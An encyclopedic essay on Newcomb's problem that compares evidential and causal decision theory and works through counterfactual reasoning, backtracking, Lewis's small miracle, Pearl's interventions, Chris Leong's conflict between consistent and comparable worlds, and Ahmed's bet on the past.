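# Counterfactuals in Newcomb-like problems: consistent worlds, fixed pasts and the evolutionary account of the conflict

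## Newcomb's problem, counterfactuals and possible worlds

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Before the agent chooses, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices either puts a million dollars in a box or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. Two decision rules that agree in almost all other cases lead to opposite choices here, and after more than fifty years philosophers still disagree about which rule is wrong.

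Much of the dispute is about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if something that is false, or may be false, were true. The word also covers the imagined world that such a claim describes. Anyone who weighs two options relies on at least one counterfactual, because they will take only one option and have to imagine the other. In Newcomb's problem, people want the imagined worlds to share one past, since the money is already in the box or not. They also want each world to be consistent, with a forecast that fits the choice and no breach of the laws of nature. It is hard to satisfy both demands. Chris Leong, who writes on decision theory, has proposed that the evolutionary origin of the two intuitions can help to reconcile them.

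### The problem as Nozick published it

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick published it in 1969.

One box holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, the being, called the predictor here, forecasts what the agent will do. It puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and the predictor knows that the agent knows. To rule out randomizing, Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

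| | Forecast was one-boxing (box full) | Forecast was two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original problem, both boxes are opaque, and the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Nozick gives no success rate (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Most versions now show the $1,000 through glass and state a success rate, such as the 99% in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). A "perfect" predictor is one that never errs.

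### Two calculations

Start with the money an agent should expect on learning that they have made a given choice. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability *q*. Given two-boxing, it is full only if the predictor slipped, which has probability 1 − *q*, and the agent collects the $1,000 in any case. So:

- one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000;
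- two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

At *q* = 0.99, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5005, where each option is worth $500,500, and above that one-boxing has the higher expected value. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough to favor one-boxing, provided that the agent values each dollar as much as the last.

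The rival argument ignores accuracy altogether. Either the million is in the box or it is not. If it is, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. Both boxes pay $1,000 more each way. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and here two-boxing dominates. The same thought works as an expected value. Let *m* be the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the box is full, and keep *m* the same for both options, because nothing the agent does now can move money in or out:

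- one-boxing is worth *m* × $1,000,000;
- two-boxing is worth *m* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The gap is $1,000 for every value of *m*, so the agent does not need to know *m*. The conclusion also does not depend on how much the agent values each extra dollar, as long as more money is better than less.

Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974) includes Nozick's reply to readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking one box and 37 for taking both. Many of the one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this is too simple, because a two-boxer fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right. He also suggested a variation that brings out the appeal of dominance reasoning, in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and somebody has been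 looking into it for a week. Whether that person sees a million dollars or an empty box, they can tell that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more.

### When dominance applies

The dominance argument depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither option dominates under this division, so dominance reasoning needs some restriction on the states to which it applies.

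Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His argument fails because studying makes passing more likely.

Dominance reasoning requires the state to be independent of the act, which can mean two things. If it means that the act must not alter the *probability* of the state, dominance does not apply to Newcomb's problem, since the box is far more likely to be full given one-boxing. If it means that the act must not *influence* the state, dominance applies. Nozick set out the first version in his original essay and then rejected it because of cases like the following.

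A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and if S is the father, the man will die of it too. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school whether or not he will die young. He reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", which seems right, because the choice changes what the man should believe about his father without changing who his father was. On Nozick's view, whether dominance applies depends on whether the act affects the state, not on whether it affects our estimate of the state.

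This strongly supports two-boxing, but Nozick cautioned that an easy case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it. Anyone who argues from the parallel has to explain why the hard case is less clear, and the explanation must not itself be a reason to decide the two cases differently. One-boxers think they have such a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing a similar example with a cancer-causing lesion in place of the gene, say that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour, whereas a lesion does neither.

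The father case and Newcomb's original problem are both *Newcomb-like problems*, meaning decisions in which the act is correlated with, but does not cause, something that affects the payoff. Such problems can arise without an exotic predictor. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people who think alike sit in separate rooms, and each decides whether to cooperate with the other. One person's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but has no effect on whether the other does.

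### Two theories, and one disagreement about "if"

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on performing it. This is the calculation with *q*, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities and favours one-boxing in the standard problem. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. This is the calculation with *m*, which favours two-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in 1978, describing the evidential quantity as an act's worth as news and the causal quantity as its efficacy in reaching the agent's goals.

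An agent who is almost certain to two-box, and who faces a 99% predictor, should have a credence of about 0.01 that the opaque box is full. EDT values two-boxing at $11,000, and CDT values it at very nearly the same, 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000. But EDT values one-boxing at $990,000, while CDT values it at about $10,000. At least for this agent, then, the theories disagree about what would happen if she one-boxed, which she almost certainly won't do.

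Robert Stalnaker made the link to counterfactuals explicit in a letter of 1972 to his fellow philosopher David Lewis. He proposed that, in working out what an act is worth, the agent should weight each outcome by the probability of a *conditional*, a sentence of the form "if I did A, then S would be the case". In symbols, with *A* > *S* for that conditional and *u* for how much the agent values an outcome,

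EU(*A*) = Σ P(*A* > *S*) × *u*(*A* and *S*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *S*. Take the sentence "if I took one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Taking a box does not cause the forecast, so Stalnaker held that the probability of this sentence is just the probability that the forecast *was* one-boxing. The same goes for "if I took both boxes, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Both sentences therefore get the probability *m*, and the CDT figures follow.

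The step depends on a particular reading of "if", and a one-boxer will say that the reading is wrong. English has more than one "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) compares two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. In the first we add a piece of information to what we already believe, while in the second we imagine history going differently. EDT's question is roughly of the first sort and CDT's of the second.

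### Possible worlds and closeness

The usual account of the second sort of "if" uses *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, and the actual world is one of them. An "A-world" is a world in which A is true. Stalnaker and Lewis developed, at about the same time, the rule that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the closest A-worlds, meaning those that differ least from the actual world.

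Whether a counterfactual is true depends largely on the restriction to *close* worlds. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room. There are many worlds where the struck match doesn't light because the room has no oxygen, but they are further away. They would be the relevant worlds if the speaker had said "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen", and the match would then have stayed unlit.

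To imagine that the match had been struck, we have to decide which actual facts to keep. We should keep the oxygen, but we can't change only the striking and keep everything else, because one of the actual facts is that the match never lit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947. He saw that the rule "keep whatever would still have been true if the match had been struck" is circular, because it uses a counterfactual to explain a counterfactual. Context settles part of this, since the same "if" clause can describe different worlds depending on what the speakers mean to keep. In W. V. Quine's example, someone discussing Caesar's brutality can say that if he had been in charge in the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons can say that he would have used catapults.

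When A is true in no possible world, there are no A-worlds to check, and the standard version of the rule counts every sentence beginning "if A were the case" as true. This is harmless in examples about matches but more of a problem for an agent whose alternative act turns out to be impossible, because any claim about what would happen if the agent took that act would then count as true.

### Determinism and backtracking

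*Determinism* is the thesis that a complete past state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. Newcomb's problem does not require it. Nozick noted in Gardner's column that someone's decisions might be predictable without being determined, and that determinism does not guarantee prediction, since events could follow laws that no procedure can compute. But it is natural to picture a very good predictor as someone who inspects the agent's brain on Monday and works out what the agent will do on Tuesday. In that case the choice depends on the earlier state of the agent's brain, and we can ask whether that state would have been different if the choice were different.

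In a *backtracking counterfactual*, a different present implies a different past. The standard everyday example comes from Lewis (1979), who borrowed it from P. B. Downing. *Layering modalities* (2014), a study of how such sentences work in English, quotes it in full. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. What would happen if Jim asked Jack for help today?

One answer is that Jack would refuse, because he is furious. This keeps yesterday's quarrel and changes only what Jim does today. The other answer is that Jack would help. Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help him. This answer keeps Jim's character and gives up the quarrel. Most people can understand the sentence both ways, though not quite at the same moment. English often marks the second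 reading with the awkward phrase "would have to have been", which speakers add when they reason back to what happened yesterday.

Lewis took the first reading to be standard and the second to be a product of special contexts. His rules for closeness favour worlds that share the actual past. This seems right as a description of how people usually talk. Whether an agent should *choose* by the usual reading is a separate question, and in Newcomb's problem doing so costs the agent a million dollars.

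Suppose the agent is about to take both boxes, and the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. She wonders what she would get if she took only the opaque box. On the standard reading, the forecast stays the same, so the box is still empty and she would get nothing. On the backtracking reading, if she were going to leave the $1,000 behind, she would have been a different sort of agent when the predictor examined her. The predictor would then have forecast one-boxing, and she would get the million. Both answers fit the rule that "if A, then C" is true when C holds in the closest A-worlds, but they differ over which A-worlds are close. She therefore cannot use the rule to decide what to do without first settling which worlds she should compare.

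## Why a shared past and a consistent world cannot both be kept

In 2022 Chris Leong argued that the trouble over which worlds to compare comes from a tension between consistent worlds and a shared past. If the predictor is perfect, a consistent world meets three *consistency conditions*:

- Match: the agent makes the choice that the predictor forecast.
- Filling: the opaque box is full if and only if the forecast was one-boxing.
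- Lawfulness: each moment follows from the last by the laws of nature.

The competing requirement, *comparability*, is that the worlds should differ only in the choice and its effects, so that the comparison is fair to the options. Nothing the agent does now affects yesterday's forecast, so comparable worlds have the same forecast and the same amount of money in the box.

### The case for consistent worlds

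If the predictor is perfect, two of the four outcomes in Nozick's payoff table never occur, because nobody gets $1,001,000 or $0. But the dominance argument depends on both, since whether the box is full or empty, the two-boxer's extra $1,000 is the difference between an outcome that can happen and one that can't. A one-boxer can reasonably ask why an impossible outcome should affect the choice.

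Leong argues this side in *Decisions ontologically shifting to determinism* (December 2022). He accepts that inconsistent counterfactuals are useful most of the time. Someone who turns left at a junction and imagines turning right will usually ignore that a right turn would have required a different brain state, with different causes. This is harmless because nothing they care about at the junction depends on those causes. In Newcomb's problem, however, the forecast depends on them and the money depends on the forecast, so the imagined world must include at least some of the changes to the past that a different choice implies.

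Leong sees no obvious way to carry back some consequences and leave out the rest. He also sees little benefit in a half-measure. A fixed past was useful mainly because it made the comparison easy to defend, and that benefit is lost once any decision-relevant part of the past changes. He therefore favours carrying everything back, though he calls the arguments inconclusive and says that, at worst, they should lead to "a productive error".

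The step from "some" to "everything" seems to be the weak one. A world that differs from ours only in the forecast and the box is surely easier to compare with ours than one that differs all the way back to the beginning of the universe. But if only the forecast and the box differed, the predictor would have examined the same brain and reached a different forecast, which would require its own violation of the laws of nature.

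Someone could also avoid the conflict by denying that anyone could predict a human perfectly. Leong replies that the contestant could be a computer program and the predictor could have access to its source code.

### The case for comparable worlds

Leong's earlier essay *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* explains comparability through a medical trial. Suppose researchers give aspirin to one group and find that its members suffer less pain than those in a group without it. If the aspirin group was healthy and most of the other group had cancer, we learn little about aspirin from the trial. Causal decision theorists have a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. The one-boxer goes home richer than the two-boxer, but only she had a million dollars in front of her.

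Gibbard and Harper gave this reply in 1978, and Wells develops it in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but a reliable observer looks at the agent the day before and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent seems to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue gets rich despite choosing poorly, since taking both boxes would add $1,000 every month. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth, just as eye colour explains Blue's.

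Wells accepts that wealth sometimes reflects good decisions. In another of his cases, a fair coin settles whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000. The difference in wealth shows who chooses better because both men face the same odds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also holds that the earnings of people who follow different rules are relevant only if they all face the same choice.

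In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has two game-show contestants argue over what comparison would be fair. Their predictor is 90% reliable, so over many games Erica, who one-boxes, averages $900,000, and Chloe, who two-boxes, averages $101,000. Chloe wants to equalize their opportunities by asking how one-boxing would have done in her games. The opaque box is full in only a tenth of those, so one-boxing would have averaged $100,000. In Erica's games, two-boxing would have averaged $901,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better in both sets of games, and Erica comes out ahead only when her average in her games is compared with Chloe's average in Chloe's games.

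A one-boxer can reply that eye colour is a bad analogy. Blue's eyes have nothing to do with how Blue decides, whereas the brain scan may detect what will produce the choice. Wells himself points out that even EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because agents know their own eye colour and so learn nothing more about the box from their choice. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, criticises the excuse that two-boxers never had the opportunity to make more money. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to make the agent choose a certain way but never has to, because the agent chooses that way anyway. Many philosophers say that such an agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also use the excuse for two-boxers.

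One-boxers still can't simply drop comparability, because comparability explains what is wrong with the man in Nozick's example who chooses baseball because graduate school would be a sign that he has a fatal gene. He is comparing the life of one man's son with the life of another man's son, much as the aspirin researchers compared healthy people with cancer patients. Leong raises the same problem with the smoking lesion, which causes both smoking and cancer. If it is unfair there to compare people who are prone to cancer with people who are not, why is it fair to compare a full box with an empty one?

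### Proving the conflict

If a world in which the agent one-boxes and a world in which she two-boxes both satisfy match and filling, they have different pasts. By match, the predictor forecast one-boxing in the first world and two-boxing in the second. By filling, the predictor filled the box in the first world and left it empty in the second. Both differences arose before the agent chose.

This argument has no premise about the laws of nature. It rules out a loose match with the actual past as well as an exact copy, since even a loose match would presumably have to agree on whether a million dollars is in the box.

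If determinism is true, a shared past conflicts with lawfulness even when no predictor is involved. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws and are exactly alike at some moment before the choice will stay exactly alike, including at the choice. So if the choices differ, the worlds must have differed at every earlier moment.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, considers a reader who might have blinked once more while reading a sentence. It seems that if the reader had done so, the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have held. It also seems that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that actually happened, including that the reader did not blink that extra time. These three claims then imply that if the reader had blinked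 once more, the reader would not have blinked once more, so at least one of the claims must be false.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* sets out the same puzzle for choices and sorts the answers. Lewis gives up the laws by allowing a small miracle just before the choice, and Dorr gives up the unchanged past. Gallow gives up the principle that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. Schwarz explains Gallow's proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* but is not convinced.

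This is awkward for causal decision theorists, who want to hold fixed whatever the agent cannot causally control. *Decision-making under determinism* observes that agents control neither the past nor the laws. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, reports that several philosophers have used the difficulty to construct counterexamples to CDT. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend deliberation by counterfactuals, but they think such cases force us to separate the counterfactuals relevant to a decision from the rest.

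People can ignore this conflict in everyday decisions. If determinism is true, someone who orders tea could have ordered coffee only if the past had been different, but the difference might have been tiny. Dorr argues that a past that approximately matches the actual one is enough to support nearly all the counterfactuals people rely on. Small differences in where a few particles were a thousand years ago don't affect how good the coffee is. In Newcomb's problem, the past has to differ in the contents of the box, which determine most of the payoff. This is unusual but not unique, since an agent could also be offered a bet on the initial conditions of the universe.

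### Chance and imperfect predictors

The conflict remains even if determinism is false. Suppose the laws leave the choice open until the last moment, so that two lawful worlds can share a complete past and then differ. Lawfulness then requires only that the laws permit each moment, given the one before. The argument from determinism fails, but the argument from match and filling still holds, because it never relied on lawfulness. And if the match *cannot* fail, only one choice is possible once the predictor has filled the box, so this one decision is determined whether or not the rest of physics is.

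With a 99% predictor, Match is no longer a strict rule, so a two-boxer sometimes finds a full box and a one-boxer sometimes finds an empty one. If determinism is false, two worlds can share everything up to the choice, including the contents of the box, and differ only in what the agent does next. The predictor is wrong in one of them, which the problem allows. So a shared past and a consistent world are compatible for a single pair of worlds. If determinism is true, the complete pasts still have to differ, but the box can have the same contents in both worlds, because two slightly different brain states might lead to the same forecast.

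What survives is a conflict about probabilities. Suppose that the box is full with probability *m* whichever option the agent takes. The predictor is then right about one-boxers with probability *m* and right about two-boxers with probability 1 − *m*. Those two figures add up to 1, but for a 99% predictor they should add up to 1.98. More generally, let *q*₁ be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and *q*₂ its accuracy for two-boxers. Then

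P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing) = *q*₁ − (1 − *q*₂) = *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1.

The gap is 0.98 for a 99% predictor and 0.80 for a 90% one. It is zero only if the forecasts are uninformative, as when the predictor is right half the time about each group. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica makes this point about a related game with money behind one of two doors. Chloe's calculation treats the door she picks as independent of where the money is, and Erica objects that the predictor would then not be reliable.

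Causal decision theorists can accept the arithmetic. An agent who is almost certain to two-box has a credence of about 0.01 that the box is full, and she keeps that credence when she imagines one-boxing. Each of the one-boxing worlds she imagines is possible, but across them the predictor is right only 1% of the time.

The same thing happens when a program chooses by *intervention*, which means setting the act from outside in a causal model and cutting it off from its usual causes. The essay *Decision theory* notes that such a program must use a probability distribution over the forecast that is independent of its choice. With an imperfect predictor, then, consistency and comparability conflict over how much weight each world should get, and no longer over which worlds are possible. Both can be satisfied only when the predictor has no predictive ability.

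### Leong's diagnosis

Leong thinks that the two demands clash because people are trying to carry the idea of a choice from one picture of the world into another. He calls this an *ontological shift*, meaning a change in one's basic picture of the world that forces old concepts into new terms. *Decisions ontologically shifting to determinism* gives three statements that cannot all be true:

- Our choices are not predetermined before we make them.
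- While we are deciding, the past and present state of the universe is fixed independently of our decision.
- At the point of decision, each brain state goes with only one possible choice.

The statements about open choices and a fixed past come from the naive picture people use when they aren't doing philosophy or science. Together they imply that a person in a given brain state could make either choice. The statement about brain states, which Leong takes from science, contradicts this.

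Leong assumes, without arguing for it, that the agent's choice is not open. But if only one choice was ever possible, the agent has nothing to compare it with, and every decision becomes trivial. Leong therefore adds an imagined world for each of the other options. These worlds have to be constructed because the other options are no longer real possibilities that the agent could have brought about, as they were in the naive picture. The naive idea of a choice provides no method for constructing them. In CDT, an agent who was about to turn left is imagined to be magically altered at the last instant so that it turns right. Leong isn't surprised that no neat method has been found, since the deterministic picture has no natural place for alternative choices.

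His own suggestion is to imagine an agent outside all of these worlds who picks the best one. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this outside agent chooses between a world where the inside agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 and a world where the inside agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, and picks the first. The outside agent can have the old, naive kind of free choice because the predictor is inside the worlds and doesn't predict what anyone outside them will do.

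This does not remove the worry about fairness. Leong lets the outside agent rank the worlds only after "we have determined that the comparisons are fair", and he concedes in a footnote that the inside agents seem to face different problems. He had once thought he could settle the case for one-boxing by showing that it doesn't require the choice to cause the past. In 2022 he wrote that this was not enough, because he had not explained why consistency should take priority over comparability after the shift. He had also stopped relying on the claim that the conditions define the problem and turned instead to the evolutionary origin of the two intuitions.

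The diagnosis plausibly explains why people expect a fixed past, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to want one. A two-boxer can accept determinism, agree that only one choice was ever possible, and still insist that the imagined worlds share the actual past. The shift to determinism also can't be the full explanation, since match and filling conflict with a shared past even if determinism is false. Leong could answer that a predictor who cannot err has the same effect here as determinism, and that seems right.

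### Uncertainty, logical time and shared evidence

Some readers objected that the universe is not deterministic, because quantum mechanics involves real randomness. Leong answered that quantum mechanics only replaces a determined state with a determined probability distribution, which leaves no more room for free will. He added that it would be foolish to attempt a quantum decision theory before anyone has a satisfactory one for Newtonian physics.

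A different objection was that determinism never took the alternatives away, because people have limited knowledge and there are always several things that, for all they know, they might do. A comment on Leong's earlier essay similarly said that the paradoxes would need perfect insight into one's own decision-making, which nobody has. Leong agrees that the idea of a counterfactual starts with cases of real uncertainty. He compares these cases to the counting numbers, which mathematicians later extended to fractions, negative numbers and complex numbers. But he moved away from his earlier attempt to build counterfactuals purely by erasing some of what the agent knows, because it did not match how people use counterfactuals.

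Uncertainty gives the agent alternatives but does not make their pasts alike. An agent who has no idea what she will do, but is sure that the predictor is perfect, has only two possibilities to consider, one with a full box and one with an empty box.

Another reader proposed distinguishing *logical time* from physical time. The agent starts with a partial description of the world and moves forward in logical time by filling in the missing details. A decision fills in the same detail in the agent and in every prediction of the agent at once. On this view, the forecast comes before the choice in physical time but not in logical time. One-boxers can then say that the contents of the box are, in one sense, still undecided, but only by redefining "the past" as whatever the description already contains. A two-boxer who cares about the money physically in the box has no reason to accept that definition.

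A related comment on the December post suggested that an agent can decide as if it knew less than it does, and then has to choose how much to forget. Leong replied that the problem remains after forgetting, because whatever policy the agent adopts still affects the prediction, and the prediction affects how well the policy does.

Vojta gives the most exact version of the appeal to uncertainty in a comment on *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*. He defines two scenarios as comparable, given a model *M* and a sequence of observations *o*, if both are possible in *M* and consistent with *o*. Counterfactuals then depend on the agent's model of the world, not on the world itself. Someone who has never worked out the sixth digit of π can reason about the case where it is 7, even though that case may be impossible.

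If *M* contains a perfect predictor and the agent hasn't seen inside the opaque box, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one are both possible in *M* and both fit what she has seen. The definition therefore counts them as comparable, and consistency and comparability no longer conflict. But it requires only that the agent's evidence be the same in both cases, whereas the two-boxer required the money in the box to be the same. The definition is also very permissive. The man who doesn't know which of two men was his father can count graduate school with the gene and baseball without it as comparable, the comparison Nozick found absurd. And with a 99% accurate predictor, all four outcomes are possible in *M*, so the definition allows both the one-boxer's comparison and the two-boxer's.

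The table below shows what each way of building the alternative gives up. It assumes a perfect predictor and an agent who is about to two-box, so in the actual world the opaque box is empty. The table includes EDT, although EDT uses conditional probabilities rather than counterfactuals.

| How to build the one-boxing world | What this gives up | The opaque box in that world |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's small miracle | Lawfulness, and match | Empty |
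| Intervention on the act in a causal model | Lawfulness, and match | Empty |
| Dorr's slightly different past under the same laws | An exactly shared past, and match if the forecast stays the same | Empty if the forecast stays the same |
| Gallow's unchanged past and unbroken laws | The rule that consequences of what would be true would also be true, and match | Empty |
| Leong's fully consistent world | Comparability | Full |
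| A different output for the agent's computation, as in Yudkowsky and Soares | Comparability, and the truth about what the computation returns | Full |
| Conditioning on the act, as in EDT | Comparability, since the probability of a full box changes with the act | Full |
| Vojta's possibilities within a model | A shared past, in exchange for shared evidence | Full if the model includes the perfect predictor |

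## Keeping the past fixed and breaking the laws

Most causal decision theorists imagine an agent acting differently by keeping the past fixed and allowing a small breach of the laws of nature just before the choice. The breach is harmless in everyday decisions, and two-boxers think it is harmless in Newcomb's problem too. But in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) described a bet on which an agent who reasons this way is certain to lose money. He later added a bet on the laws of nature. Philosophers have since proposed several repairs to the theory.

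### Weighting outcomes by counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper's rule of 1978 applies Stalnaker's idea directly to outcomes. The agent weights the value of each possible outcome *O* by her credence that *O* would come about if she did *A*:

U(*A*) = Σ Cr(*A* > *O*) × V(*O*).

Cr is her credence and V is the value she puts on an outcome. She should choose the act with the highest U.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) uses a watch to illustrate how this differs from EDT. Someone who learns that they own a Rolex has evidence that they are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but someone deciding whether to buy one should expect that buying it would leave them poorer, because a Rolex costs a lot.

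The formula works only if every act has a definite outcome. If a coin toss is truly chancy, it may be false that the coin would land heads and also false that it would land tails, and then the weights no longer add up to 1. Lewis and James Joyce later gave versions of CDT that don't require definite outcomes. Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that their versions agree with Gibbard and Harper's whenever each act does have a definite outcome. This is true of the acts in Ahmed's bets, so the bets are a problem for all three versions.

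### Lewis's small miracle

Nobody can apply the formula without knowing which worlds count as closest. Lewis answered this in 1979 with a ranking, from the most important requirement to the least:

1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match.

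Suppose that the world is deterministic and that the agent in fact takes both boxes. The worlds in which she takes one box include:

- A world with no breach at all. Its past has to differ from ours at every moment.
- A world with exactly our past until just before the choice, when a neuron fires that did not fire in ours. It has one small breach and an enormous region of exact match.
- A world with our past and the extra neuron, followed by a clean-up that brings it back into line with our future. Taking one box leaves traces in memories, light and moving air, so the clean-up needs a large breach.

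On Lewis's ranking, the closest world is the one with the extra neuron firing and no clean-up. A clean-up would require a large breach of the laws, and avoiding large breaches takes priority. The extra firing requires only a small breach, which Lewis called a "small miracle", and the long stretch of exact match with the actual world outweighs it. After the miracle, events follow the actual laws again. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the example of a button on Nixon's washing machine that he doesn't press. In the closest worlds where he does, an extra neuron fires, he presses the button, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

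The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* argues that CDT makes a deterministic robot imagine a contradictory world, with the same laws, the same past and a different act. This is too strong as a criticism of Lewis. His miracle breaks *our* laws, but the imagined world follows its own slightly different laws, so it is possible. It is also disputed whether Lewis's ranking selects such worlds. Adam Elga argued in 2000, using statistical mechanics, that it does not.

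The timing of the miracle matters too. In the comments on Schwarz's post *Why would you do that?*, Gallow discusses the sentence "if I had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed", which he credits to Ned Hall. If the miracle changed the shirt's colour at noon, Bob would certainly notice. The imagined day therefore has to start earlier, with the speaker putting on a pink shirt in the morning in the ordinary way.

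Schwarz's own worry in the post is about what motives a person would have had if she had acted differently. His example is someone who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If she would still have been afraid at the edge, then a glitch in her brain took her there, and she would presumably turn round at once and see a doctor. People don't have that in mind when they wonder about going. If she would not have been afraid, going might look attractive to her, because a world in which she stands there without fear may be better than the actual one. Schwarz thinks that both answers lead to wrong advice. Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty, since a miracle just before the choice would make a two-boxer take one box while she still had all her reasons for taking both.

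### The same move on a causal graph

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, reached a similar construction without possible worlds. He draws a graph in which each arrow shows that one thing directly influences another. For Newcomb's problem the graph has two paths:

- agent's state on Monday → forecast → opaque box → payoff
- agent's state on Monday → choice → payoff

The arrows represent equations. The agent's state on Monday determines both the forecast and the choice, the box is full if the forecast was one-boxing, and the payoff depends on the box and the choice. *Intervening* on the choice means deleting the equation that produces it and setting its value by hand, which leaves everything upstream unchanged.

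If the agent is by nature a two-boxer, the forecast was two-boxing and the box is empty. When we intervene and set her choice to one-boxing, her state on Monday does not change, so neither do the forecast and the box, and she gets nothing. Deleting the arrow serves the same purpose as Lewis's miracle, because it frees the choice from its causes without changing them, but it involves no neurons. Psychologists have tested whether people think of their own choices in this way, but the method does not depend on the results.

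With a perfect predictor, the imagined worlds come out like this:

| What the agent is in fact about to do | The world where she one-boxes | The world where she two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box, so the box is empty | $0, and the predictor has erred | $1,000, the actual world |
| One-box, so the box is full | $1,000,000, the actual world | $1,001,000, and the predictor has erred |

In each row, one of the two worlds contains a mistake by a predictor that never makes mistakes. Many two-boxers accept this because they think the imagined mistake is only a way to isolate what the act causes.

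### The bet on the past

Ahmed's first case raises a serious problem for the device. Billy tells Suzie that he has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and that she must take one of two bets on it. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

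P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true and thinks that she is free to take either bet.

In the closest worlds where she raises her hand, and in the closest worlds where she lowers it, that Christmas Day is exactly as it actually was. P therefore has the same truth value in all of them. If her credence in P is *p*, the formula gives:

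- Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1;
- Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is, so under CDT she should raise her hand. But if she raises it, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, and a bookmaker could repeat the offer and collect a dollar from her every time.

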